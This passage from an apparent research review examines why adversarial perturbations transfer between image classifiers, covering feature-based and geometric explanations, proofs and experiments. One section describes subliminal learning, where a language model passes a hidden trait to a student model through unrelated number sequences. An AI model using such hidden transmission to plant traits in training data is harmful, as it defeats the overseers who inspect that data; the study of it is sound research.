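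Engstrom and colleagues argue that the second network must have copied features, as they hypothesised, and not weights, because their experiment worked even when the two networks had different architectures. They also reject the idea that enough examples labelled in agreement with the first network would reproduce it whatever features it used. This is true of a linear classifier, which a fairly small number of labelled points can determine, but deep networks have far more freedom. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations are a direct counterexample, because a new network trained on images with these perturbations learned almost nothing useful.

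This reply succeeds against the strong form of the geometric explanation, but it doesn't rule out shared model biases. Copying across architectures must pass through features, but the networks may use the same features because they share a bias. The five architectures that Ilyas and colleagues compared were all convolutional networks trained by gradient descent. Suppose that such networks all rely more on fine texture than on overall shape, even where shape predicts the class equally well. A ResNet-50's perturbations would then contain texture, which the other architectures would learn easily. The texture would count as a useful feature because it predicts the correct labels, but the networks would all rely on it because of their shared bias.

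### Subliminal learning

A language model can copy a trait from another model through training data that seem unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared when the two models shared a base model and disappeared when they had started independently. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student have the same starting weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher's weights, even when the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the student was trained only on random noise, to match teacher outputs that play no part in naming digits. It still classified more than half of real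 digits correctly, but only if it had the teacher's starting weights.

The second network in the relabelling experiment starts from fresh random weights and may have a different architecture. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect disappear under these conditions. The relabelling result would tell us little about features if it depended on this mechanism, so the comparison supports Engstrom and colleagues' reply, at least if the effect really requires a common start.

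Findings from 2026 differ on that point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between two families of language models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. For example, after training on numbers generated by an OLMo model, a Qwen student chose tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4 per cent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters passed between copies of one Qwen model through answers to unrelated instructions. But a student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent on the same task, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

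However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied these conditions separately, in language models without chat training, and found that teacher and student did not need the same starting weights, architecture, size or training text. Its experiments used different models and traits from the earlier ones, so its positive result doesn't show that the earlier negative results were mistaken. But independent starting weights are now weaker evidence against hidden copying than they seemed in 2025. If unlike models can pass on a trait through meaningless numbers, they must share some structure, which could come from similar training data or similar training biases. This leaves the same uncertainty about language models as about image classifiers.

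### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel explain the relabelling result by the shape of the decision boundary, without dividing features into robust and non-robust. They start from the fact that natural images fill very little of the input space. Most lists of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and the ones that look like photographs lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In the simplest picture, this surface is a flat sheet of paper in a room. Training and test images all lie on the sheet, so a classifier's accuracy on them doesn't depend on how it labels points above or below the sheet.

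According to Shamir and colleagues, training has two phases. In the first, the boundary between classes moves until it lies almost flat against the sheet. In the second, it develops shallow dimples, which in their example pass just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. The network can keep the dimples shallow if its output changes steeply in the vertical direction. An adversarial perturbation is then a short vertical step across the boundary at a dimple. It looks like noise because it is almost perpendicular to the direction in which real pictures of guacamole lie.

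They have some evidence for this picture in real networks. When they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. They also estimated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and split PGD perturbations into parts along the surface and perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part was almost enough on its own to change the predicted class. The part along the surface was small and hardly affected the output, but people could interpret it. When the attack changed the prediction from 8 to 2, for instance, this part began to open the two loops of the 8.

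When the model is applied to a two-class version of the fixed-target experiment, the sheet is at height zero and "cat" is everything above the boundary. The attack moves each image by 2ε, enough to cross a dimple of depth ε and go ε beyond it.

| | Where the cats are | Where the guacamoles are |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the first network | −ε | +ε |
| Training images for the second network | −2ε, labelled "guacamole" | +2ε, labelled "cat" |
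| Boundary of the second network | −ε | +ε |

Shamir and colleagues argue that the second network's boundary first lines up with the new, warped sheet of training images, then bends back by ε to put each image on the correct side. It ends up where the first network's boundary was. An ordinary cat image, at height zero, is above this boundary, so the second network labels it "cat".

If this is right, it weakens the argument against the strong form of the geometric explanation. Height is zero for every natural image, so it cannot predict the image's class. The perturbations would lie entirely in a direction that is useless for classification, yet the second network would still do well on ordinary images.

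The difficulty is in the last row of the table, which Shamir and colleagues support with a schematic drawing. In the second network's training set, every image labelled "cat" is at height +2ε and every image labelled "guacamole" is at −2ε, so height alone separates them. A flat boundary at height zero would fit these images with a margin of 2ε, twice that of the dimpled boundary. Ordinary photographs would lie exactly on the flat boundary, so the network would have no basis for classifying them. A boundary with its dimples reversed would have an even wider margin, 3ε, and would misclassify every ordinary photograph. The account needs a reason why training would produce the boundary with the smallest margin of the three. Real networks have thousands of perpendicular directions, and "up" may differ from one image to the next, so a single flat boundary may not be available. But that also makes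 the second boundary's position harder to predict.

Random targets are a more serious problem for the model. In the two-class picture, half the cats and half the guacamoles move up, and the rest move down. Each label then has the same mixture of cats and guacamoles at the same height, so the second network cannot learn which photographs are really cats. Taken literally, the model predicts chance accuracy on ordinary images, yet accuracy was higher with random targets than with fixed ones on both image collections. The leakage that Goh measured could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

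The measurements also depend on how well the autoencoder captures the image surface. Shamir and colleagues say that image compression works mainly by discarding some of the finest detail. Fine detail is present in real photographs and may help predict their class, so some of what they measure as "off the surface" could be what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the off-surface directions correspond to non-robust features and that the two accounts may be complementary. But a quantity that is zero for every image cannot correlate with the label, so the correspondence can hold only if natural images vary in those directions.

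The dimpled manifold model does not fully explain why networks share adversarial directions. Two networks could both have boundaries close to the image surface, yet their outputs could change fastest in quite different directions perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem and hope that the common shape of the image surface will help to explain it.

### Whether the definition excludes anything

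The same geometry causes trouble for the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature f, he points out, there is a non-robust feature f′ that agrees with f on all the data. One way to build it is to take a feature f that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let h be the height above the sheet of natural images:

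f′(x) = f(x) + 100 · h(x)

On natural images h is zero, so f′ equals f and is just as useful. But a downward step of 0.02 changes f′ from 1 to −1 for a cat. The definition therefore counts f′ as a useful, non-robust feature, even though its usefulness comes entirely from f, which is robust, and h adds only fragility. Whether such a feature matters depends on whether classifiers compute it, so Nakkiran concludes that the definition depends heavily on which classifiers one considers. Goh also constructed features of this kind in a separate 2019 comment.

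Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definitions allow these mixtures. They reply that the fixed-target result counts against such mixtures, which should make a network trained on attacks against f′ fail on ordinary images. They add that their experimental results are stronger than their theory captures, and leave a more precise theory of features to future work.

The fixed-target experiment still supports the finding, but the definition of "non-robust features" is too weak. If every distribution has such features automatically, the claim that two models share them is empty. The claim becomes testable only if the fragile part must predict the label by itself. The experiment approximates a test of this requirement because the robust part counts against the correct answer there.

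In Shamir and colleagues' model, the height of an image above the boundary is itself a mixture like f′. It combines a steep dependence on height, which carries no information about natural images, with a dimple whose direction depends on the class. Shamir and colleagues would expect a second network trained on perturbations of this mixture to succeed on ordinary images, while Engstrom and colleagues would expect it to fail. They disagree about how networks train, which one could test with artificial images that lie exactly on a flat surface. Nakkiran designed his non-transferring perturbations to move images only off the image surface. A second network trained on them learned the shifted labels and failed on the correct ones, as Engstrom and colleagues would expect. This evidence is indirect because he used other networks to steer the perturbations and did not measure the surface itself.

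### Proofs that perturbations encode the training images

Two theoretical papers explain how a perturbation of a single photograph can contain information about all the classes. During training, gradient descent repeatedly adds multiples of the training images to the network's first-layer weights, with a sign that depends on the label. The input gradient is a combination of those weights, so a perturbation computed from it is partly a blend of the training images.

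Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Training adjusts only the hidden layer and continues indefinitely. They also assume that the training images x₁, …, x_N are nearly perpendicular to one another. Under these conditions, an earlier theorem implies that the network's decision for any image z has the same sign as

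F(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

Here ⟨xₙ, z⟩ is the dot product, which measures how similar the two images are, yₙ is the label of xₙ, and the λₙ are positive weights within known limits. The network in effect adds up the training labels, weighting each by λₙ and by its image's similarity to z.

The strongest attack on this boundary moves an image along u or in the opposite direction, where u is the sum of the λₙyₙxₙ, scaled to length 1. Every perturbation is therefore the same weighted sum of the training images, with images from one class added and images from the other subtracted.

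The next step is to train a second network on the perturbed images. Let tₙ be the target label of image n, so that the perturbed image is xₙ + εtₙu. If the perturbed images are still nearly perpendicular, the same theorem applies with new positive weights μₙ, and the second network's decision has the sign of

G(z) = Σ μₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ + εtₙu, z⟩ = Σ μₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + ε (Σ μₙ) ⟨u, z⟩

The proof uses the fact that tₙ² = 1. Each perturbation has the same sign as its label, so multiplying the two cancels the sign, and all the perturbations contribute in the same direction, u, whatever the labels are. Since ⟨u, z⟩ is F(z) multiplied by a positive number, this part of G classifies z as the first network does. The other part comes from the visible photographs, whose contributions mostly cancel when the targets are random.

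Kumano and colleagues consider a test image in d dimensions that is weakly similar to all N training images. They show that, after division by the sum of the weights, the photographs contribute at most on the order of d/N, while the perturbations contribute on the order of d/√N. With enough images, the perturbations outweigh the photographs and the second network agrees with the first. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little similarity to the rest.

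Fixed targets are harder to handle, and a short calculation shows why. With two classes, tₙ = −yₙ. Let S be the sum of all the yₙxₙ, and suppose that the weights within each network are equal. Then

G(z) is proportional to (ε/‖S‖ − 1/N) · ⟨S, z⟩

The second network gives the correct answer only if ε is greater than ‖S‖/N. For nearly perpendicular images of length about √d, that threshold is about √(d/N), which is also the order of the largest perturbation the proof allows. The visible photographs and the perturbations are therefore about equally strong, and the outcome depends on constants the theory does not determine.

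Kumano and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each image splits into a robust and a non-robust part, and that the first network uses only the non-robust part. But that is much of what the fixed-target experiment is supposed to show. Li and Li (2024) give the assumption some support in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. They prove that ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust feature, but their proof is for data with a specified structure that contains both kinds of feature.

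The theorem's requirement that images be nearly perpendicular is also far from realistic. For N images of equal length, every pair must have a cosine below 1/(3N) in absolute value. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this limit is less than 0.00001, but among any 50,000 directions in 3,072 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.017 in absolute value.

A second proof removes this requirement. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, allow any data distribution, any training time and an ordinary one-step gradient attack, and they give the two networks independent starting weights. In exchange, the hidden layer has to be very wide. In a wide enough network, each hidden unit's weights barely move during training, so the set of units that respond to a given image hardly changes. This makes it possible to calculate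 the input gradient. For the simplest loss function, the perturbation of image xₙ is parallel to

(T/N) Σ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ

where T is the training time. With the standard ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a randomly initialised hidden unit responds to both images. The perturbation is again a sum of all the training images, each with the sign of its label, but now images similar to xₙ count for more. The remainder ξₙ comes mainly from the random starting weights. Its size stays roughly constant, while the main term can grow with the training time and with the square root of the number of pixels.

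From this, Kumano and colleagues prove that with random targets, the second network classifies an image the same way as the first if the image is far enough from the decision boundaries of two functions that approximate the networks, and both functions assign it the same class. More input dimensions always make the distance conditions easier to meet. Larger perturbations, more images and longer training help only up to a point.

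The proof requires a network width that grows with the square of the number of input dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 would mean more than nine million hidden units even before other factors. In the paper's experiments with 100-dimensional artificial data, however, a width of about 100 was enough. A larger limitation is that the proof covers two-layer networks, and the only features it can show to be present in a perturbation are the training images themselves, whereas deep networks probably use more abstract patterns.

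The formula also gives a reason for the gradients of two networks trained on the same images to align. The main term is the same for both, and only the remainder depends on their separate starting weights. But the main term depends on the architecture as well as on the images and labels, because it includes Φ, which depends on the activation function and on how the starting weights are drawn. A different type of network would therefore weight the same images differently.

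Neither proof requires meaningful labels. Kumano and colleagues demonstrated this for their proof about perpendicular images, using 1,000 "images" of pure noise in 10,000 dimensions. They gave the images random labels and trained a network to memorise the labels. They then added that network's perturbations to 10,000 new noise images and trained a second network on the result. The second network classified 99 per cent of the original 1,000 images correctly, although it had not been trained on any of them. A network trained on the same kind of noise without perturbations scored 50 per cent. As in Wallace's example with 32 points, there was no predictive feature to learn, and the second network had recovered labels that the first had memorised.

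The copying was much weaker for real image datasets when the perturbations were added to noise. A second network trained on the perturbed noise reached 27.9 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 30.2 per cent on clothing, but only 10.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. A new network learned something useful from the CIFAR-10 perturbations only when they were added to real photographs. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike natural images for a network to extract features from it that work on photographs.

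The formula for wide networks also implies that two networks trained on the same images with the same random labels would have aligned gradients, because they would have the same main term. If they had separate sets of images with independent random labels, their main terms would be unrelated, and the cosine between their gradients would be zero on average. With real labels and large separate samples from one distribution, both main terms would approach the same average, so the gradients would still align.

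## Perturbations built not to transfer, or to fool two models differently

Ordinary PGD perturbations transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns something about clean images. Because PGD perturbations usually have both effects, we can't tell from them whether one effect depends on the other. Nakkiran therefore looked for perturbations that fool only one network.

He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source model, then ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the source model's loss for a wrong class t. The modified attack lowers a sum:

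(source model's loss for t) + (average loss of the ten other models for the correct class y)

Suppose the attacker wants the source model to classify a picture of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against the sky, so following the ordinary gradient may make the picture bluer, which will also affect other networks that associate blue with planes. In the modified attack, a bluer picture raises the second loss, so the attack has to find a change that affects only the source model.

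Nakkiran tested the perturbed images on a new ResNet-18 not used in the attack, and also built a fixed-target training set from them. The last two columns show the accuracy of a network trained on that set.

| Attack | Fools source model | Targeted transfer | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
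| PGD, length up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A transfer rate of 0.8 per cent is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. If a network misclassifies 7 per cent of clean images and its errors are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, it would predict the attacker's chosen class about 0.8 per cent of the time without any attack.

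### Why there are so many model-specific directions

At these perturbation sizes, almost every image has a direction that fools the source model alone. This is compatible with gradient alignment. Suppose that, at some image, the input gradients of any two of these networks have a cosine of 0.2. The part of the source model's gradient that is perpendicular to the other ten gradients has 93 per cent of the gradient's length. An attacker who takes a small step along that part loses only 7 per cent of the effect on the source model and barely affects the other ten models.

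In the same example, the cosine with a new network's gradient falls from 0.2 to about 0.06, not to zero. The modified attack can go further because it pushes the ten networks towards the correct class. In the fixed-target set, however, that push may add evidence for "dog" to a picture of a dog that is labelled "frog". The new network would then learn a stronger association between dog features and the label "frog", so a score of 2.5 per cent doesn't prove that the perturbations lack useful features of the target class.

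Random targets avoid this problem because the extra evidence for the original class is then unrelated to the label. Crawford and colleagues built both versions with a ResNet-50 and four comparison networks. Accuracy on the random-target set fell from 62.0 per cent with ordinary PGD to 11.3 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. On the fixed-target set, it fell from 33.4 to 7.8 per cent. The random-target result is better evidence that models learn almost nothing about the target class from these perturbations.

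However, the new networks did learn something from the perturbations. Renaming the classes doesn't make clean photographs harder to classify, so a network trained on them with shifted labels should give the shifted label more than 90 per cent of the time. Nakkiran's networks did so only 71 to 76 per cent of the time. They probably relied partly on a pattern in the perturbations that clean photographs lack, like the leftover third coordinate in the earlier toy example.

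Model-specific perturbations are also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial images with the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the source model had seen in training. Ordinary PGD images kept their target label 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for images from the modified attack. The source model classified 85.7 per cent of the modified-attack images correctly after these changes.

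### Whether transfer and teaching are the same measurement

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result, arguing that the link between transfer and generalising features is stronger than before if making perturbations non-transferable also stops new networks from learning anything useful from them. How much the result strengthens that link depends on whether the tests of transfer and of learning could easily have given different results.

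For a very simple classifier, they can't. Suppose the two classes are labelled +1 and −1, and the weight vector w is the average of the training images, each multiplied by its label. The classifier outputs the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ for an image x. Let δₙ be the perturbation of image n and tₙ its random target.

- Transfer: the perturbation moves the output of a classifier trained on ordinary images towards the target by tₙ⟨w, δₙ⟩.
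- Teaching: a classifier trained on the relabelled images has weights v equal to the average of tₙ(xₙ + δₙ). The targets are random, so the photographs average out to about zero, and v is roughly the average of tₙδₙ.

The average margin of the second classifier on clean images, positive when it is right, is then

average of y⟨v, x⟩ = ⟨v, w⟩ ≈ average of tₙ⟨w, δₙ⟩

The right-hand side is the average transfer effect. If a set of perturbations doesn't transfer to this kind of classifier, the classifier can't learn from them either, whatever they look like.

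The equality holds because all the weights come from the data. It fails in the earlier toy example, where perturbations along an uninformative coordinate fool both classifiers, but a new classifier trained on the perturbed data learns nothing useful. Perturbations that transfer but aren't useful for training would therefore be good evidence for the strong form. Ordinary PGD perturbations transfer and are useful for training, while the modified ones have neither property, so comparing them provides little evidence about this case.

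The result is also hard to read as support for shared features because the ten comparison networks have the same training data, architecture and training procedure as the new network. Suppose an ordinary perturbation contains a useful pattern, a direction common to ResNet-18s because of their architecture, and a quirk of the source model. The modified attack would remove everything except the quirk, so transfer and teaching would disappear together even if the architectural direction had caused most of the transfer.

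Nakkiran's comparison networks, like those of Crawford and colleagues, had the same architecture as the source model and were trained with the ordinary labels. Networks that share only one of these with the source model would be more informative. For example, ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels could help remove architectural directions from the perturbations while leaving predictive patterns in place. If a new network could still learn from the resulting perturbations but they no longer transferred, the architecture would be the likely cause of transfer.

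### Are adversarial examples features by default?

One argument for treating adversarial examples mainly as features relies little on transfer, because networks trained on the same task might develop the same faults that involve no useful pattern. On this view, the relabelling result is much stronger evidence. The non-transferring perturbations show that bugs exist, but an attacker needs an extra term in the loss to find them, which suggests that features are the normal case.

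The caution about transfer is right, but whether the point about default behavior holds depends on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues measured how much successful PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 changed the average output of four comparison networks. They scaled the change so that 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. The table gives the share of attacks that scored below 0.1 and are therefore likely to be bugs specific to the ResNet-50.

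| Limit on each pixel value | Score below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Small attacks therefore often find model-specific weaknesses without any extra term. But the figures for small perturbations may be too high. If two networks respond to the same direction but the second has a larger margin, a perturbation that barely fools the first may hardly change the second's output. The shared direction would then be counted as a bug.

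Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly, gives some independent support for the distinction. It made model-specific weaknesses rarer but left shared ones about as easy to exploit. The share of likely bugs at 1/255 fell from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent, while the average length of the smallest perturbation that exploited patterns common to the comparison networks stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for adversarially trained networks.

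The need for an extra term also does not favor either explanation. An attack that follows the source model's gradient includes whatever part of that gradient other networks share, and removing that part takes extra work whether it comes from predictive patterns or from a common architecture.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a task in which a network becomes brittle although the data contain no brittle direction. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either white (every value +1) or black (every value −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. About 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks whether the average value is positive identifies every image's colour correctly, even if an attacker changes each value by almost 0.9.

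A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels was far more fragile. A change of 0.01 per value flipped its answer for almost every test image. Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without the pixel noise, a mislabelled white square would be identical to the correctly labelled ones, and no network could fit both labels. The pixel noise makes every square slightly different, so the network can fit the wrong labels, but only by making its output change very steeply.

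The network was robust after a single pass through the data and became brittle later, so stopping early, with no other change, was enough to get a robust function. Training can therefore cause brittleness by itself, as the weak form of the geometric explanation requires, although the brittle function doesn't improve accuracy on new squares.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove that wrong labels have this effect more generally. If much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each containing one class, then with enough training images every ball will probably contain a mislabelled one. A classifier of any kind that fits all the labels must misclassify that image, which is at most the ball's diameter away from any other image in the ball.

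The theorem, however, explains only part of the fragility on the squares. All the white squares lie within 0.1 of pure white in each value, so the nearest mislabelled one can be up to 0.2 away. The theorem guarantees that a change of 0.2 is enough to fool a classifier that fits every label, but the ResNet-18 failed at 0.01. The rest of the fragility must come from how the network fits the wrong labels.

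Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, reach a similar conclusion for real images. Their theorem drops the requirement that each ball contain a single class, but on handwritten digits it would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images to guarantee an effect that experiments already show with 50,000. They also prove that this guarantee cannot be much improved without further assumptions about the data or the classifier. In their experiments, human labelling mistakes did less harm than random errors at the same rate. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, but report that removing wrong labels is not enough to make networks robust.

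Engstrom and colleagues argue that the squares support the same conclusion as the robustified training set, because the same kind of network stays robust on the squares when there is no label noise or overfitting.

Nakkiran gives no transfer rate for this brittleness, so the task doesn't show whether networks share it. Two networks trained on the same 10,000 squares have to fit the same thousand or so wrong labels, which could align their gradients. The common cause would then be in the data, but it would be specific to that sample and would not predict the colour of new squares. This source of alignment should disappear if the networks are trained on separate samples.

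### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Two models trained on the same data can also be vulnerable to different perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell two handwritten digits apart. Both were more than 98 per cent accurate, and over 60 per cent of perturbations transferred between them. They then added an XOR pattern to the images, in which the class depends on whether two values match. A quadratic model can use this pattern, but a linear one can't. Both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones, and fooling both required combining them. The models' architectures determined which useful pattern each could learn.

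In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues call it a "same mistake" if the target model gives an adversarial image the same wrong class as the source model does, and a "different mistake" if it gives another wrong class. They count only images that both models classified correctly before the attack.

Most perturbations that transferred caused both models to make the same mistake. Pairs of models with more transfer also made the same mistake more often, with a correlation above 0.99 in every case in the main comparison. But even very similar models sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, different mistakes made up about 20 per cent of the results of a one-step targeted attack between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. Those networks differed only through randomness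 in training, such as the order of the images. Larger perturbations caused the same mistake more often without reducing the share of different mistakes.

The table gives counts for targeted PGD attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with VGG-16 (another convolutional network) as the target model. In the last column, the attack had to fool both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, a third convolutional network.

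| Result | Attack on ResNet-18 | Attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| Only ResNet-18 fooled, not VGG-16 | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| VGG-16 makes a different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| VGG-16 makes the same mistake | 426 | 842 |

In the first column, VGG-16 gave the same wrong class as ResNet-18 in 426 of its 676 mistakes, or 63 per cent. This is a problem for the strong form of the geometric explanation, because an architecture contains no information about which output stands for "dog" and which for "frog". A shared direction unrelated to labels could push both networks across a boundary, but they should then agree on the new class only about one time in nine. The training labels are the obvious candidate for what links the direction to a class.

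Two networks can also make the same mistake because some classes look alike. An untargeted attack on a cat might end at "dog" in both networks because "dog" is the nearest alternative. Choosing targets at random, as the attacks in the table did, largely avoids this problem. On a collection of 100 aircraft types, where chance agreement is 1 per cent, 6.0 to 9.8 per cent of VGG-16's mistakes on targeted attacks made against ResNet-18 were still the same wrong type.

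Attacking ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together nearly doubled the number of same mistakes by VGG-16. Waseda and colleagues explain that such an attack favours features that many models use, and note that different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. But far fewer of these perturbations fooled ResNet-18, and as a share of those that did, different mistakes rose from 5.5 to 7.2 per cent. The increase in same mistakes is the clearer result, and it shows that directions common to ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 also tend to work on VGG-16. All three are convolutional networks, so a bias common to that family could still be responsible.

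### One perturbation with features of two classes

Waseda and colleagues propose that a perturbation can contain non-robust features of several classes. If it contains both "dog" and "frog" features, a model that relies more on the "dog" features will classify the image as a dog, while another model may classify it as a frog.

To test this, they computed perturbations that each pushed two models towards different random classes. On CIFAR-10, more than 90 per cent of these attacks succeeded on both models. They then made two training sets from the same perturbed images, labelling one with the first model's targets and the other with the second model's. New networks trained on each set had the following accuracy on ordinary test images.

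| Models attacked | Label | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's target | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's target | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | First model's target | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Second model's target | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | First model's target | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| Two VGG-16s | Second model's target | 11.0% | 73.1% |

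In every pair, at least one new network learned a good deal from each set of labels, so the perturbed images must carry useful information about both targets. Random targets allow some leakage of robust features, and these perturbations were up to 1.0 long, twice the limit in the original relabelling experiment. Leakage could explain part of the accuracy, but it would have to be much larger than Goh's estimate to explain most of it.

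Waseda and colleagues say that accuracy was above chance for all pairs, but two of the ResNet-18 results, both from perturbations aimed at a VGG-16, are 10.2 and 11.0 per cent. A ResNet-18 reached 63.5 per cent with another such set, so it can learn from some of VGG-16's perturbations. The two low-scoring runs may have failed in training, or the networks may have learned a cue that clean photographs lack.

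These results also help separate general learning ability from similarity to the source model, which the earlier comparison of five architectures could not do. VGG-16 did better than ResNet-18 in five of the six rows, including on perturbations aimed at ResNet-18s, and was 0.3 points behind in the other. This suggests that general learning ability matters more than similarity, though two convolutional architectures are a very small sample.

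### Whether a geometric account predicts the same results

The accuracy of the new networks is informative because the strong form of the geometric explanation doesn't predict it. The high success rate of the double attack isn't evidence for shared features. If two input gradients have a cosine well below 1, an attacker can combine them to push each model towards a different class, whatever the gradients represent.

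The weak form is less restrictive, because "using the same features differently" leaves open why models differ. Waseda and colleagues illustrate the idea with two linear classifiers and 1,000 equally predictive weak features. The first classifier weights the features 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and the second uses the same weights in reverse order. Both are more than 99 per cent accurate, and the cosine between their gradients is about 0.5. If an attacker reverses the first 500 features, the first classifier's accuracy stays above 90 per cent, while the second's falls below 10 per cent.

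Since all the features are equally predictive, the data favour equal weights, so the unequal weights must come from something else, such as the architecture, the starting weights or chance in training. In this example the data determine which directions are useful, but which of those an attack can exploit depends on the model it targets.

Superposition, the explanation Gorton and Lewis favour, could produce the same pattern. If features overlap differently in two networks, small activations of the same useful features could add up to "dog" in one and "frog" in the other, and a new network could learn something from either set of labels. To distinguish this account from that of Waseda and colleagues, researchers would need to know which features overlap in each network. Gorton and Lewis can measure superposition exactly only in toy models, where they know the true features in advance.

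## Models trained on disjoint or different data

Most of the networks compared so far learned from the same images, so their shared directions could come from quirks of those images, such as wrong labels that every network fit. Training the source and target models on different images removes this possibility, and researchers have done so since 2013.

### Two halves of a digit collection

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three small networks, each with two hidden layers and no convolutions:

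- network A, with 100 units in each layer, on the first half;
- network B, with layers of 123 and 456 units, also on the first half;
- network C, with 100 units in each layer, on the second half.

Each network misclassified about 2 per cent of ordinary test images. For each network, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to every test image that would make that network misclassify it, then tested the changed images on the other two networks. In a second round, they enlarged each change without altering its direction, from a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

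| Source and target | Training images | Layer sizes | Errors, smallest change | Errors, enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Same | Different | 26.2% | 98% |
| B to A | Same | Different | 6.25% | 96% |
| A to C | Disjoint | Same | 5.9% | 43% |
| C to A | Disjoint | Same | 8.2% | 27% |
| B to C | Disjoint | Different | 5.1% | 22% |
| C to B | Disjoint | Different | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise of similar size | | | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

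Sharing training images seems to matter a great deal for the smallest changes made on network A, since 26.2 per cent of them fooled B, which was trained on the same images, and only 5.9 per cent fooled C, which was trained on different ones. It made little difference for changes made on B, of which 6.25 per cent fooled A and 5.1 per cent fooled C. The smallest changes are also a poor guide to gradient alignment, because they only just cross the source network's decision boundary and may fall just short of the target's.

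The enlarged changes are more informative, especially if we compare two sources on the same target, so that the target's fragility doesn't affect the comparison. Network B misclassified 98 per cent of the images made on A and 50 per cent of those made on C. A and C have the same layer sizes, so the main difference is that A learned from the same images as B. Network C misclassified 43 per cent of the images made on A and 22 per cent of those made on B. Neither A nor B shared C's training images, but A had the same layer sizes as C. Sharing images and sharing layer sizes therefore each about doubled the error rate. These are single networks, so some of the differences may be due to their random starting weights. Changing layer widths also alters the architecture much less than adding convolutions would, for example.

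Szegedy and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations do not result only from overfitting to one model or one selection of training images. Even where enlarged perturbations transferred least, from network B to network C, they caused eight times as many errors as random noise did. The two networks had different layer sizes and no training images in common.

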